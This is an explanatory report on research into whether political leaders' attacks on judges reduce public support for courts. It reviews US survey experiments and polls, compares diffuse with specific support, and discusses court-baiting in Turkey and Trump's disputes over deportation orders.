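# How political leaders' attacks on judges affect public support for courts

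## Public support for courts and how researchers measure it

Presidents, ministers and governing parties sometimes respond to a defeat in court by attacking the judges who ruled against them. They call the judges biased, corrupt or partisan, or say that an unelected court had no right to decide the matter. Political scientists have long studied public support for courts, and in recent years many have asked whether such attacks reduce it. Most of the research concerns the United States Supreme Court, and fewer studies cover courts in Europe, Africa and elsewhere.

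In this report, an attack is a public statement by a political leader or ally that denies a judge's or court's honesty, impartiality or right to decide. Even sharp disagreement with a ruling's reasoning does not count.

### Why courts depend on acceptance

Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 78* in 1788 that the judiciary has no influence over "either the sword or the purse". The executive commands force and the legislature commands money, so a court that gives a government an order must rely on other officials to carry it out. Armaly, in *Influence of Politicians on Public Support for the Judiciary*, argues that elected officials, who want above all to be re-elected, are unlikely to enforce the rulings of an unpopular court. He points to officials in the American South who refused to desegregate schools after *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and to county clerks who refused marriage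 licences to same-sex couples after *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. A court cannot avoid the problem by ruling only as the majority would like, because part of its job is to protect people the majority dislikes. James Gibson, a political scientist whose work appears throughout this field, concluded in a guest post for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that legitimacy is the only political capital courts have.

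### Diffuse and specific support

The standard terms, diffuse support and specific support, come from the political scientist David Easton. Nelson and Gibson (2018), in *Has Trump Trumped the Courts?*, quote his 1965 definition of diffuse support as "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Specific support is satisfaction with an institution's recent actions, and pollsters usually measure it by asking whether people approve of how the court is doing its job.

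Researchers took some time to turn diffuse support into survey questions. According to *A Structural Model of Specific and Diffuse Support*, Easton complained that an early measure by Murphy and Tanenhaus captured opinions of the Supreme Court's performance instead. Gregory Caldeira and Gibson took up the problem in 1992, defining diffuse support as an "unwillingness to make or accept fundamental changes in the functions of the institution" (quoted in Davis and Hitt's *Supremely Polarizing*, 2026). For a court, diffuse support, or legitimacy, means willingness to keep its powers and independence intact even when one dislikes its rulings. Someone with strong diffuse support can think a judgment terrible and still object to abolishing the court or taking cases away from it.

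The usual example is *Bush v. Gore*. In December 2000 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to stop a recount of Florida's ballots, which in effect made George W. Bush president. Democrats had good reason to be angry, yet Gibson and his co-authors found that diffuse support did not decline among Democrats and rose among Republicans. Some years later, Gibson and Nelson (2016) described a similar split in *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court*. Public ratings of the Court's work had fallen sharply, but its legitimacy was more secure than many people supposed.

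Polls from Marquette University's law school show much the same pattern. In 2025, only 49% of respondents approved of the Court, while large majorities supported the authority of courts, according to *New poll national survey finds majority support for recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions*. In another Marquette national survey, 84% thought a president must obey a Supreme Court ruling, including more than three-quarters of each party's supporters, despite a very large partisan gap on approval. That question is related to diffuse support but doesn't measure it directly, because a person can believe that a president must obey the Court and also want Congress to add six new justices to it.

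Researchers disagree about how closely the two kinds of support are connected. Gibson and his colleagues have generally found a weak connection, which they attribute to a "positivity bias." People who follow a court in the news also see the robes, the bench and the marble building, which remind them that judges are not ordinary politicians. Easton left more room for diffuse support to erode. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), he argued that it is normally independent of performance in the short run, but that prolonged discontent can wear down even strong attachments and a sudden shock can do so quickly.

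Davis and Hitt believe that the United States has reached that point. They combined surveys from 2012 to 2024 that asked the same six questions, and found that Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of diffuse support up to 2016 and clearly different levels from 2020 on. Democrats' support then fell by a further 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, between May and June 2022, when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson*. Republicans' support did not rise in response, although their party had won. Davis and Hitt argue that the older findings date from decades when neither party lost before the Court all the time, whereas one party now does. They also report that people with the highest specific support scored 0.62 higher on diffuse support than people with the lowest, other things equal. Both measurements come from a single survey in April 2024, so the figure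 cannot show which attitude influenced the other.

### Trust and confidence

Many polls ask how much "trust" or "confidence" people have in the courts, rather than asking about either kind of support in these terms. A typical example is an AP-NORC poll that AP reported in *Republicans and independents have warmed on Supreme Court since 2022 abortion ruling* (2025), in which about a third of American adults had "hardly any confidence at all" in the Supreme Court.

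In *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003) compared the confidence question with several measures of legitimacy in a 2001 national survey. Confidence reflected both short-term and long-term judgments, but satisfaction with the Court's current performance had the greater influence. More than twenty years later, Davis and Hitt treat confidence simply as an indicator of specific support. Gibson told Pacific Standard, for its article *Supreme Confidence*, that confidence is too sensitive to current politics and that questions about changing the court's structure get closer to lasting beliefs.

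The distinction between trust and diffuse support matters most for evidence from outside the United States. In *Framing the Judiciary*, Juzgenbayev (2025) notes that most comparative researchers have studied trust, confidence, perceived fairness or support for judicial power instead of diffuse support, so knowledge of what shapes diffuse support across countries is limited. Trust in courts can also change for reasons unrelated to politicians. European research that Juzgenbayev reviews links it to how quickly lower courts resolve cases. A fall in trust during a campaign against judges may therefore mean that people are ready to let the government take control of the courts, or only that they are frustrated by delays.

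### Three questions and a score

Nelson and Gibson measured diffuse support by asking respondents to rate three statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The table shows the statements, paraphrased, and the answers from their 2017 survey.

| Statement | Supportive of the Court | Not supportive |
|---|---|---|
| If the Court began making many decisions that most people disagree with, abolishing it might be better | 57.0% | 13.3% |
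| The Court should have less independence and pay more heed to what people want | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| The Court will inevitably get mixed up in politics, so there should be stronger ways to control it | 37.5% | 28.2% |

Disagreement with each statement counts as support for the Court. Far more people reject abolishing the Court than reject stronger control over it. On each statement, more than a quarter of respondents took neither side. Because agreement always counts against the Court, people who tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content will look less supportive than they are.

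A respondent's score is the average of the three answers, with 5 the most supportive and 1 the least. For example, someone who in June strongly rejects abolishing the court (5), rejects making it less independent (4) and has no view on controlling it more strongly (3) scores 4.00. If the same person moves to the midpoint on independence in August and doesn't change the other two answers, the score falls to 3.67. Nelson and Gibson subtract the first score from the second, so this one-step drop on one question gives a change of −0.33.

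A group's mean would change by −0.11 if one person in three moved down one step on one of the three questions and nobody else moved. Davis and Hitt found a drop of 0.07 among Democrats in 2022 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is nearly the drop that would result if every Democrat in the sample moved down one step on one of three questions. The comparison is rough because Davis and Hitt's six questions include some that Nelson and Gibson did not ask.

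### Kinds of attack

Politicians' hostile remarks about judges range from ordinary disagreement, such as saying that a court misread the law, to efforts to drive a judge from office. Charles Geyh, a law professor whom Nelson and Gibson quote, remarked that presidents have disagreed with rulings all the time. He found Donald Trump unusual because Trump challenged the courts' role itself. In Geyh's account, Trump cited no law and treated the fact that judges had blocked his order as proof in itself that they had exceeded their authority.

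Personal insults go further. Trump called Gonzalo Curiel, a federal district judge, a "hater" and, by September 2016, while still a candidate, "a very hostile judge". Both phrases are attacks because Trump was denying that Curiel could be impartial. But they concern only Curiel, so someone who believes them can still expect a fair hearing from other judges.

In February 2017, Trump, by then president, called another district judge, James Robart, a "so-called judge", challenging his right to decide at all. Trump also called Robart's ruling "ridiculous", which taken alone is only rude disagreement. A day later he told his followers to blame Robart "and court system" if something happened, extending the criticism from one judge to the whole judiciary. A real attack often mixes several types like this, which makes it harder to classify than the ones researchers write for their surveys.

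Some critics accuse judges of being politicians, as Trump did when he said that the courts were "so political". Nelson and Gibson explain why researchers regard this accusation as especially dangerous. Americans accept that judges hold principled convictions, even ideological ones, but withdraw support when they think that judges act strategically, for a party or for themselves. In *Experimentally Measuring Responsiveness to Criticisms of the U.S. Supreme Court as Antidemocractic*, Morgan modelled his test messages on congressional press releases. One message makes a related complaint, that nine unelected judges can override the will of the voters. This objection concerns the judges' right to decide, so it would apply even if all nine were honest.

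Calls for impeachment add a threat. When the only ground is a ruling the speaker dislikes, every other judge can see that a similar ruling might put their own job at risk. (Actually removing the judge would be court curbing, the general name for measures that reduce a court's power or independence.) Organised smears use a different method, in which officials, friendly media and anonymous accounts spread discrediting stories about particular judges over months. Listeners who do not know where a story began cannot discount it as a politician's grievance.

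Barack Obama's 2010 State of the Union address is a good test of where criticism of a ruling becomes an attack on the court. Obama first acknowledged the separation of powers, then rebuked the Supreme Court for reversing "a century of law" in *Citizens United*, a recent ruling on campaign spending. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, objected that the president had called out the Court for doing its job. In the days after the speech, Vice President Joe Biden said that the decision was "dead wrong" and that "we have to correct it", which Armaly reads as a challenge to the Court's final say on the Constitution.

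By the definition above, neither man made an attack. Obama objected to the ruling's break with earlier law but accused nobody of dishonesty or partisanship. Biden's remark comes closer, but legislators can respond to a ruling with a new statute or a constitutional amendment and still accept that the Court had the right to make it. If either man had said that the justices ruled as they did to help Republican donors, that would have been an attack. Some listeners surely heard an attack anyway, and a definition based on the speaker's words doesn't account for that.

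### What experiments and polls can show

In a survey experiment, researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask all of them the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in party, age, media habits and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the messages. Nelson and Gibson divided 2,111 people into four groups. Each group read that either Trump or a bipartisan group of law professors had criticised the Supreme Court, either for failing to follow the Constitution or for being "politicians in robes". This design lets researchers measure the effect of the speaker separately from the effect of the charge, which they cannot do with a real episode.

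An experiment can measure a message's effect only against the comparison groups it includes. Every group in Nelson and Gibson's experiment read a message, so the experiment can show whether one message did more harm than another, but not how much harm any of them did compared with no message. Armaly included a control group, whose members only answered the questions a second time. Wording also limits what an experiment can show. Morgan's "political" message says both that the Court reads the Constitution incorrectly and that the justices follow their own political preferences, so people could be reacting to the criticism of the Court's reasoning or to the attack on the justices' motives.

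The larger difficulty is that a respondent reads one paragraph and answers questions minutes later, whereas a citizen may hear the same accusation weekly for ten years. Davis and Hitt think it implausible that a single exposure to a disappointing decision would shake diffuse support, and they object to researchers treating such null results as proof that diffuse support is stable. The same caution applies to a single hostile message. Prior exposure can also hide an effect. Nelson and Gibson found that Trump's criticism moved opinion less than they had expected, and they suggest that Americans had heard so much of it that they treated it as "cheap talk". If so, an experiment in 2017 could measure only the effect of one more attack on people who had already heard many.

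Polls repeated over years capture long-run changes in opinion, with real leaders, rulings and replies, but it is hard to tell from them what caused a change. In August 2026, a Bloomberg report by Stohr, *Trump's attacks fuel Supreme Court's sinking public approval*, attributed a slide among Republicans to the president's attacks after he lost cases. But the Court had also just ruled against their president, and Republicans might have soured on it even if he had kept quiet. The polls behind the report also measure only approval, which can fall a long way before people want to weaken the Court. Gallup put approval at a record low of 33% that July, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Public approval of Supreme Court drops to lowest level on record*.

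A panel interviews the same people repeatedly, so a change in support can't come from a different mix of respondents. Davis and Hitt's panel shows that most Democrats and most Republicans lowered their diffuse support between May 2022 and April 2024. Disappointment with rulings doesn't easily explain the Republican decline, given how often their side was winning. But everyone in the panel lived through the same two years of decisions, ethics stories and political attacks, so there was no group that had missed the attacks to compare them with.

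## Experiments in which a president or candidate attacks the courts

Davis and Hitt's panel had no comparison group, but an experiment can include one. In August 2017, during Donald Trump's first term, Nelson and Gibson tested whether his criticism of the Supreme Court changed people's diffuse support for it. Their respondents belonged to a national panel at Washington University in St. Louis and had answered the same three questions about the Court in June.

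Half the sample read criticism from Trump, and the other half read the same criticism from a bipartisan group of distinguished law professors, whom Nelson and Gibson included as a baseline for judging Trump's effect. Only the charge that the justices are "politicians in robes" clearly meets the earlier definition of an attack, because it denies that they are impartial. The other charge, that they ignore the Constitution, is sweeping but closer to a disagreement about law.

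### The president and the professors

Nelson and Gibson expected the worst damage when Trump made the "politicians in robes" charge. The table shows the average change in diffuse support between June and August, on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Speaker | "Politicians in robes" | Not following the Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Law professors | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Trump | −0.07 | −0.11 |

Trump's attack was associated with one of the smaller declines. The decline was by far the largest for the professors' version, about what would result if everyone in the group had answered one question one step lower.

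Everyone in the experiment read some criticism, so only the differences between groups are causal estimates. When the criticism came from professors, changing the charge from the Constitution to politics lowered support for the Court by 0.29. When it came from Trump, the same change raised support by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Among people who read the "politicians in robes" charge, support was 0.25 lower when the charge came from professors than when it came from Trump.

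The −0.07 on its own is much harder to interpret. Trump's attack had no effect if support would have fallen by 0.07 over the summer anyway, but it lowered support by 0.17 if support would otherwise have risen by 0.10. Nelson and Gibson conclude that Trump's criticisms are not associated with any change in support, but their data support only a narrower claim, that his attack did no more harm than his legal complaint and much less than the same attack from professors.

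Nelson and Gibson report one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so give p-values half as large as those from the more usual two-tailed tests. Averaged over both speakers, support fell by 0.19 after the political charge and by 0.08 after the legal one, a difference with a p-value of 0.04. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible here because earlier research had led them to predict that the political charge would do more harm. The difference between the professors' two charges (p < 0.001) is convincing with either test. The overall difference between Trump and the professors isn't significant even with a one-tailed test.

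The experiment's one firm result concerns law professors. Nelson and Gibson suggest that people gave the professors more weight because they were professionals judging their own field, and because ordinary Americans may not hear from them every day. They advise legal elites to choose their words carefully so that they don't harm the institutions they want to protect. But the professors in the experiment were experts, distinguished, bipartisan and unfamiliar, and the design can't show which of these qualities mattered.

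Expertise can't fully explain the results. Law professors know at least as much about the Constitution as about judges' motives, yet their complaint that the justices ignore the Constitution was associated with a decline in support of only 0.03. To reduce support, a trusted speaker apparently also has to accuse judges of something that people regard as disqualifying in a judge.

### Who believes the speaker

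Nelson and Gibson proposed the "cheap talk" explanation in their first article. The next year, in *How does hyperpoliticized rhetoric affect the US Supreme court's legitimacy?* (2019), they proposed a different one based on source credibility, which is how much a listener believes and trusts the person making a claim. Using the same two speakers and a national sample interviewed several times, they found that criticism from either Trump or the professors reduced the Court's legitimacy only among people who considered that speaker credible. Those people were also more likely to agree with the criticism.

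The small average declines in the Trump groups could mean that hardly anyone took his attacks seriously, or that people who find him credible reacted and others did not. For example, if 40 people in 100 trust a president and each lowers their support by 0.25 after an attack, while the other 60 do not react, the average falls by only 0.10, which is about the size of the declines in the Trump groups.

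Nelson and Gibson think that Trump posed a limited threat to the courts because most Americans distrusted him, and that a more credible critic, inside or outside government, could do considerable damage with similar attacks. By the same reasoning, a president would be more dangerous to the courts if more people trusted him.

However, the results on credibility are weaker causal evidence than the comparison of speakers, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about Trump but not to trust him. People who trust him differ from others in party, in the news they follow and perhaps in how readily they accept complaints about courts from anyone.

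Nelson and Gibson report in the first article that their conclusions hold for Republicans and Democrats separately, which is in some tension with the second article. If trust in Trump had closely followed party lines, Republicans should have reacted more to his criticism than Democrats did. Perhaps many Republicans in 2017 didn't trust what he said about the Supreme Court, even if they had voted for him. The party groups may also have been too small to show a modest difference, since only about 530 people received each of the four messages, before any division by party.

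### Supporters lose faith and opponents gain it

Armaly had found a much stronger split a few months earlier. He recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose users are not representative of Americans. In October 2016, 708 people took part in an experiment about Hillary Clinton, then the Democratic presidential candidate. In November, 503 took part in one about Trump, who had just won the election.

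Participants first said how far they agreed with seven statements hostile to the Court. Some were accusations, for instance that it favours some groups over others. Others were proposals to weaken it, such as removing justices who keep ruling against the majority. Participants then answered questions about their age, income and education, so that they would forget their first answers. Next, a control group rated the seven statements again. Armaly led the other participants to believe that Clinton or Trump had made these remarks in a recent speech, and asked whether they agreed with them.

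The control group's answers hardly changed. In the other groups, the change depended on how people felt about the politician, which Armaly measured with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table gives the approximate ranges.

| Change in support for the Court, compared with the control group | Feeling towards Clinton | Feeling towards Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Support rose | 0 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
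| No clear change | 30 to 55 | 20 to 50 |
| Support fell | 55 to 100 | 50 to 100 |

Support for the court fell most among the speaker's most devoted supporters. Armaly scored changes in support from −1 to 1, and the difference between the people who felt coldest towards the speaker and those who felt warmest was 0.64 in the Trump experiment and 0.93 in the Clinton experiment. These figures compare the two extremes, so they do not give the average effect of an attack. A politician whom half the country loves and half hates could produce a large difference without changing the national average.

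The changes are also suspiciously large. If Armaly divided each change by the largest change possible, 0.64 corresponds to more than two and a half points on the original five-point scale, which is a large shift after reading a few sentences. The way he asked the questions may explain part of it. A Trump supporter who at first rejected making the Court less independent had to decide, the second time, whether to disagree with Trump. Answering "agree" might reflect a new opinion of the Court or just support for Trump. Nelson and Gibson kept the criticism separate from the questions, so their respondents could give an opinion of the Court without endorsing or contradicting anyone by name.

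Armaly tested one less worrying explanation. Many Americans don't know whether the Court leans left or right, but they know that Clinton is a liberal. A liberal who hears her criticise the Court might conclude that it is conservative and support it less for that reason. That person would be reacting to what the Court does rather than to who dislikes it. To test this, Armaly had people place themselves and the Court on a five-point ideological scale before and after the remarks. If someone places herself at 2 and moves the Court from 5 to 3, the distance between them falls from three points to one, a change of −2.

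In his chapter, Armaly finds that changes in how far people thought the Court was from their own views had no significant effect on support, and he concludes that people reacted purely to whether they liked the speaker. His earlier summary for an LSE blog, *Why an attack on the Supreme Court by Donald Trump* (2018), reports a small exception. People in the Trump experiment who came to see the Court as further from their own views did lower their support, although feelings about the politician still mattered more.

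### Fights over a nominee

Democrats' and Republicans' views can also move apart when politicians argue about a nominee who is not yet a justice. *How Political Contestation Over Judicial Nominations Polarizes Americans’ Attitudes* (Rogowski and Stone 2019) reports a conjoint experiment run in January 2017, in the first days of Trump's presidency. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented profiles whose features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. The 2,500 respondents gave 10,000 evaluations of possible nominees who differed in age, sex, race, law school, current job and stated view of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling. Some profiles also included statements from Trump and from Senate Democrats about matters such as the nominee's experience, character and personal beliefs.

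Respondents said whether they supported the nominee and answered questions about the Court's legitimacy, some of which asked what the Court "will have become". Without the politicians' statements, Republicans and Democrats differed by 0.08 points on a five-point scale in their support for nominees, and by 0.03 in their views of the Court's legitimacy. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. With the statements, the gaps grew to 0.68 and 0.31, as Republicans became more favourable and Democrats less so. Rogowski and Stone present evidence that the statements had this effect by changing people's beliefs about whether the nominee would be impartial.

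Unlike in the other experiments, Trump was speaking about his own nominee, and the opposition came from Senate Democrats. Because the two sides' statements appeared together, a Republican's more favourable view of the Court might reflect trust in Trump or irritation with the Democrats. Feelings about Trump seem to have mattered less than party for legitimacy. In profiles with statements, the legitimacy gap between people who had a favourable opinion of him and those who did not was 0.15, about half the gap between the parties.

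The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about presidential attacks than about political conflict over the courts in general. But it does show diffuse support dividing along party lines after starting out almost identical across parties. Unlike Armaly's participants, these respondents weren't asked whether they agreed with a named politician when they rated the Court.

### Trump's own tweets and speeches

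Researchers wrote most of the messages tested so far. Some experiments have used Trump's own words, which makes the test more realistic, but many respondents have heard the message before.

Researchers writing in the *Journal of Information Technology and Politics* showed respondents real tweets by Trump, including one directed at James Robart, the judge he had called a "so-called judge". The tweets changed specific support for the Supreme Court but not diffuse support. The change in specific support depended on how strongly people already believed in democratic values. These results fit the usual theory well, since specific support should be easier to shift than diffuse support.

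The test was indirect, though, because the tweet attacked an unnamed district judge and the questions were about the Supreme Court. The researchers argue that most people would read the tweet as a general attack on judges who interfere with law enforcement, and that anyone who knew its actual target would only make an effect harder to find. If they are right, the change in specific support is all the more impressive. But the lack of change in diffuse support is less reassuring than it would be if Trump had attacked the Supreme Court itself.

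Markovits and O’Donohue (2025), in *The Court of Public Opinion*, used video to study Trump's attacks on a prosecutor instead of a judge. Prosecutors don't decide cases, and the public has less reason to see them as neutral. But Trump's accusation, that the legal process was a political weapon, resembles the one he makes against courts. The experiment also had a proper baseline. According to Dolan (2025), in *Elite rhetoric about Trump’s prosecution had limited impact*, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 3,000 Republicans and independents, between October and December 2023, to watch one of three videos:

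- Trump denouncing his prosecution as "election interference" and an attack on democracy
- Jack Smith, the special counsel prosecuting him, explaining that the law applies equally to everyone
- an unrelated clip about artificial intelligence, as a placebo

The researchers took all the clips from the business channel CNBC so that the source would not signal a strong partisan slant. They also chose the case over Trump's alleged mishandling of classified documents, which legal experts considered one of the strongest against him.

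Trump's video had no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes: support for Trump, support for the prosecution and prosecutor, support for democratic norms, and hostility to the other party. Markovits and O'Donohue acknowledge in their preprint, *Trump's Prosecution in the Court of Public Opinion*, that they had expected otherwise. In an article for Lawfare before the 2024 election, they contrasted the result with widespread concern that such rhetoric would produce a backlash against the prosecution or a demand for retribution.

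Smith's video changed more minds. It reduced the intention to vote for Trump among people who did not view him favourably. Among Trump supporters, it sharply reduced approval of Smith, more than Trump's attack on the case did. Dolan adds that the video slightly increased opposition to retaliation, such as firing the prosecutor, among people who leaned Republican, but not among strong Republicans.

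Trump's supporters were also slightly more likely to believe the factual claims in the case against him after watching his speech. Dolan suggests this may be because Trump concedes some facts, such as having the documents, and disputes the prosecutors' motives instead.

### Familiar attacks

Familiarity with Trump may explain why his words had so little effect in 2017 and 2023. Nelson and Gibson think that people had learned to ignore him, while Markovits and O'Donohue suggest that their respondents had already absorbed his message, so another minute of it had little further effect.

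Both ideas predict that one more attack will have no effect. Diffuse support is still intact if people ignore the attacks, but if they absorbed them long ago, the attacks had already damaged it before the survey.

The timing of the studies is some evidence that people react less to Trump's attacks as they become familiar with them. Armaly found a large reaction to Trump in November 2016, before Trump had taken office and attacked Robart. Nelson and Gibson found little reaction the following August, and Markovits and O'Donohue found none six years later. In Armaly's own experiments, the reaction to Clinton, who had no comparable record of attacking judges, was larger than the reaction to Trump. But the samples, the questions and the target of the attacks changed from one study to the next, so the trend could easily have another cause.

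Experiments on topics other than courts show that a very familiar speaker can still change his followers' views. *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (2021) reports a panel experiment in which people read several statements by Trump attacking the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election. Those who approved of his performance as president lost trust in elections and became more likely to think that the election was rigged. General belief in democracy and support for political violence did not measurably change.

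That experiment used several statements, while most of the court experiments used only one, so the amount of exposure may matter. The novelty of the message may matter too, because supporters have not spent years hearing a position that a politician adopted only recently. PsyPost's *Trump’s anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* describes an online experiment with 1,305 American adults in which Trump's voters moved towards a position that was new for him. Trump's old complaints about judges have little effect, but a new one might have more.

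### Gains that hide losses

A small average effect can also result from strong reactions in opposite directions. Suppose that 40 of 100 people like a president and lose 0.30 points of support for the Court when he attacks it, while the 60 who dislike him gain 0.20. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looks only at the average will report that the attack had no effect.

In Armaly's results, supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions. *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality* (Dolan 2023) reports a partly similar pattern for tweets that violated democratic norms. Trump's supporters became less committed to political equality and inclusiveness, while people who disapproved of him may have become more supportive of the rule of law. These changes concern different principles, so one does not really offset the other.

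Support for the Court can fall in one party without rising in the other. LSE's *When the Senate plays politics with Supreme Court vacancies* (2022) describes an experiment in which some people read about Senator Mitch McConnell's part in fights over vacancies on the Court. Democrats who read the story reported less diffuse support than they had before, and less than Democrats who read a story about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Republicans' support didn't change. The McConnell story described political manoeuvring rather than an attack on judges.

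Opposite reactions that cancelled out are a poor explanation for the two main null results. If they had occurred in the 2017 experiment, Trump's criticism should have lowered support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats, but Nelson and Gibson reached the same conclusions for both parties. The 2023 experiment included no Democrats, the group most likely to rally to the prosecutor. Independents and Republicans who disliked Trump could have offset some losses among his supporters, but Markovits and O'Donohue compared people by their opinion of Trump and emphasise how little his rhetoric affected anyone.

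The 2019 article suggests an explanation between the two, in which people who trust the speaker become less supportive of the Court and everyone else's support stays about the same. The average then falls slightly because most listeners hardly change their views, even if nobody becomes more supportive.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern among supporters and opponents of the speaker, compared with similar people who read no attack.

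| Explanation | Speaker's supporters | Speaker's opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore a familiar attacker | No change | No change | No change |
| Supporters absorbed earlier attacks | No change, from an already low level | No change | No change |
| Losses and gains offset each other | Lower | Higher | Close to zero |
| Only people who trust the speaker react | Lower | No change | Slightly lower |

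An experiment to test whether opposite reactions offset each other would need a group that reads no attack, and would need to measure trust in the speaker and support for the Court well beforehand. The clearest evidence of offsetting would be a significant fall in support for the Court among the speaker's supporters and a significant rise among opponents. Researchers could also check whether changes in support vary more among people who read the attack than among those who did not. They should if the attack moves people in opposite directions, even when the average change is the same in both groups.

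To test the effect of familiarity directly, the researchers could give some people one of the president's usual accusations and others an equally serious accusation that he has never made. If his supporters react only to the new one, either they ignore the old one because it is familiar or it has already lowered their support for the Court. Telling these explanations apart requires data from before the attacks began. Supporters' diffuse support should have stayed about the same since then if they ignored the attacks and fallen if they absorbed them, though unpopular rulings in the meantime could account for part of any decline.

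If an attack lowered support for a court among the politician's supporters and raised it equally among his opponents, it would still harm the court, even though average support stayed the same. Armaly points out that a politician who expects an unwelcome ruling can turn his own supporters against the Court in advance, and then refuse to enforce the decision with less fear of losing their votes. His opponents' greater loyalty to the Court does little to deter him, because they would never have voted for him anyway.

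The experiments on Republicans' reactions may also be out of date. In 2017 Trump was criticising a Supreme Court that had not yet ruled against him on tariffs and birthright citizenship. By August 2026 he had attacked justices he appointed, and Republican approval of the Court had fallen from 79% to 58% in less than a year, according to Gallup figures in The Straits Times' *Trump’s attacks fuel US Supreme Court’s sinking public approval*. His supporters may have discounted his complaints about judges in 2017 and taken them more seriously after those rulings.

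## How an unpopular ruling strengthens an attack

Republicans whose opinion of the Supreme Court fell in 2026 could have been reacting to its ruling against Trump's tariffs or to his attack on the justices. It is hard to separate the two causes after most attacks on judges, because leaders have little reason to denounce a court that has just ruled in their favor.

### Separating the ruling from the attack

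In an ideal experiment, researchers would tell some people about a ruling they welcome and others about a ruling they dislike, and half of each group would also read a politician's attack on the judges. The table gives invented results on the 1-to-5 scale of diffuse support.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome ruling | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Unwelcome ruling | 3.5 | 3.1 |

In this example, an unwelcome ruling lowers support by 0.3 even if nobody attacks the court. An attack lowers support by another 0.4 after an unwelcome ruling, four times the 0.1 drop it causes after a welcome one. In real events, pollsters can mostly observe only two of the four support levels, 3.8 after a welcome ruling without an attack and 3.1 after an unwelcome ruling with one, because leaders don't attack rulings they like. A pollster who saw support fall from 3.8 to 3.1 might therefore blame the attack for the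 whole 0.7 drop.

Pollsters could interview people after a ruling and before the leader responds, but leaders often respond within hours. Winners and losers hear the same attack, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disliking the ruling, because the losers are usually the leader's own supporters, who also find him more credible.

Leaders occasionally attack a court before it rules. The New Republic's *Trump's Threats to Defy Courts Go Nuclear* reports that Trump raged at the Supreme Court after oral arguments over birthright citizenship displeased him, and that he claimed the people were on his side. A survey taken between such an attack and the ruling could measure the attack's effect without the ruling's, although some of the leader's supporters would already expect to lose.

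### Court-baiting

Leaders can also try to provoke an unpopular ruling that they can then attack. In *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts*, the political scientist Andrew O'Donohue (2025) calls this "court-baiting". A leader adopts a popular policy that is very likely illegal. Judges must then either let it stand or strike down something voters want. If they strike it down, the leader accuses them of obstructing the will of the people and uses the public's anger to win support for weakening the courts.

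O'Donohue, who also worked on the video experiment about Trump's prosecution, gives two reasons why this can succeed. First, even voters who value checks and balances usually care more about immigration, crime or the economy. Second, most people seldom think about courts and feel much more strongly about their president.

O'Donohue's main example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power in 2003 at the head of a religiously conservative party, and during his first term the country's staunchly secular courts issued dozens of decisions limiting his government's influence over state institutions. They had also repeatedly upheld a ban on Islamic headscarves at universities. AlterNet's *'Destructive': Harvard political scientist lays out 'playbook' for Trump's attack on courts* quotes at length an *Atlantic* article in which O'Donohue argues that Erdoğan chose the headscarf as his issue because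 it would rouse the public and force a confrontation with the judges.

In February 2008, Turkey's parliament passed a constitutional amendment to let women wear headscarves at universities, and the Constitutional Court overturned it a few months later. *Turkey's headscarf debate* (Schachter, 2013), a radio report from the week after the decision, later posted online, described Prime Minister Erdoğan as "livid" and the dispute as a kind of referendum on the will of the people. The Court had not yet explained its decision, so the public heard his complaint before the judges' reasons. O'Donohue writes that Erdoğan's attacks on the ruling later won him widespread support for overhauling the judiciary.

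Erdoğan's motives are less clear than the order of events. According to MERIP, a research organisation that covers the Middle East, he carefully avoided the headscarf issue from 2002 to 2007 because he did not want to seem to defy the generals, which disappointed his devout voters. After a landslide election win, his party felt free to please them. He could have proposed the amendment to set a trap or only to satisfy his base.

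It is also debatable whether the policy was illegal. MERIP points out that the ban came from the Constitutional Court's interpretation of constitutional provisions on secularism and equality, not from an explicit rule. Erdoğan's party was changing the constitution to get around that interpretation. His supporters could reasonably think the judges had overreached, so Turkey is a less clear example than a case where a government breaks an explicit rule.

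O'Donohue (2026) argues in *How Courts Undermine Democracy* that judges can be independent of an elected government and still damage democracy, for instance when a group outside the government controls who becomes a judge. If a court does favour one side, the judges' behaviour may explain the other side's loss of support as much as a leader's attacks do.

### Trump and deportation

O'Donohue believes that Trump is using immigration, his most popular issue in 2025, in the same way. He contrasts two poll results. In one, 82% of American adults agreed with the general principle that a president should obey federal court rulings even if he disagrees with them. In the other, 40% of adults, and 76% of Republicans, agreed that Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 22% would have agreed with both statements. But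 O'Donohue thinks Trump is unlikely to win majority support for overriding the courts.

Democracy Docket's *Trump's New Plan to Undermine Judges* describes a possible example from May 2025. Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Boston, had ordered the government to give people at least 15 days' notice, and a chance to object, before deporting them to a country other than their own. The government tried to send eight men to South Sudan without giving them that chance. Murphy found that the government had "unquestionably" violated his order, but he let it propose a remedy and accepted the Justice Department's suggestion to hold the men at an American base in Djibouti while they contested the transfer.

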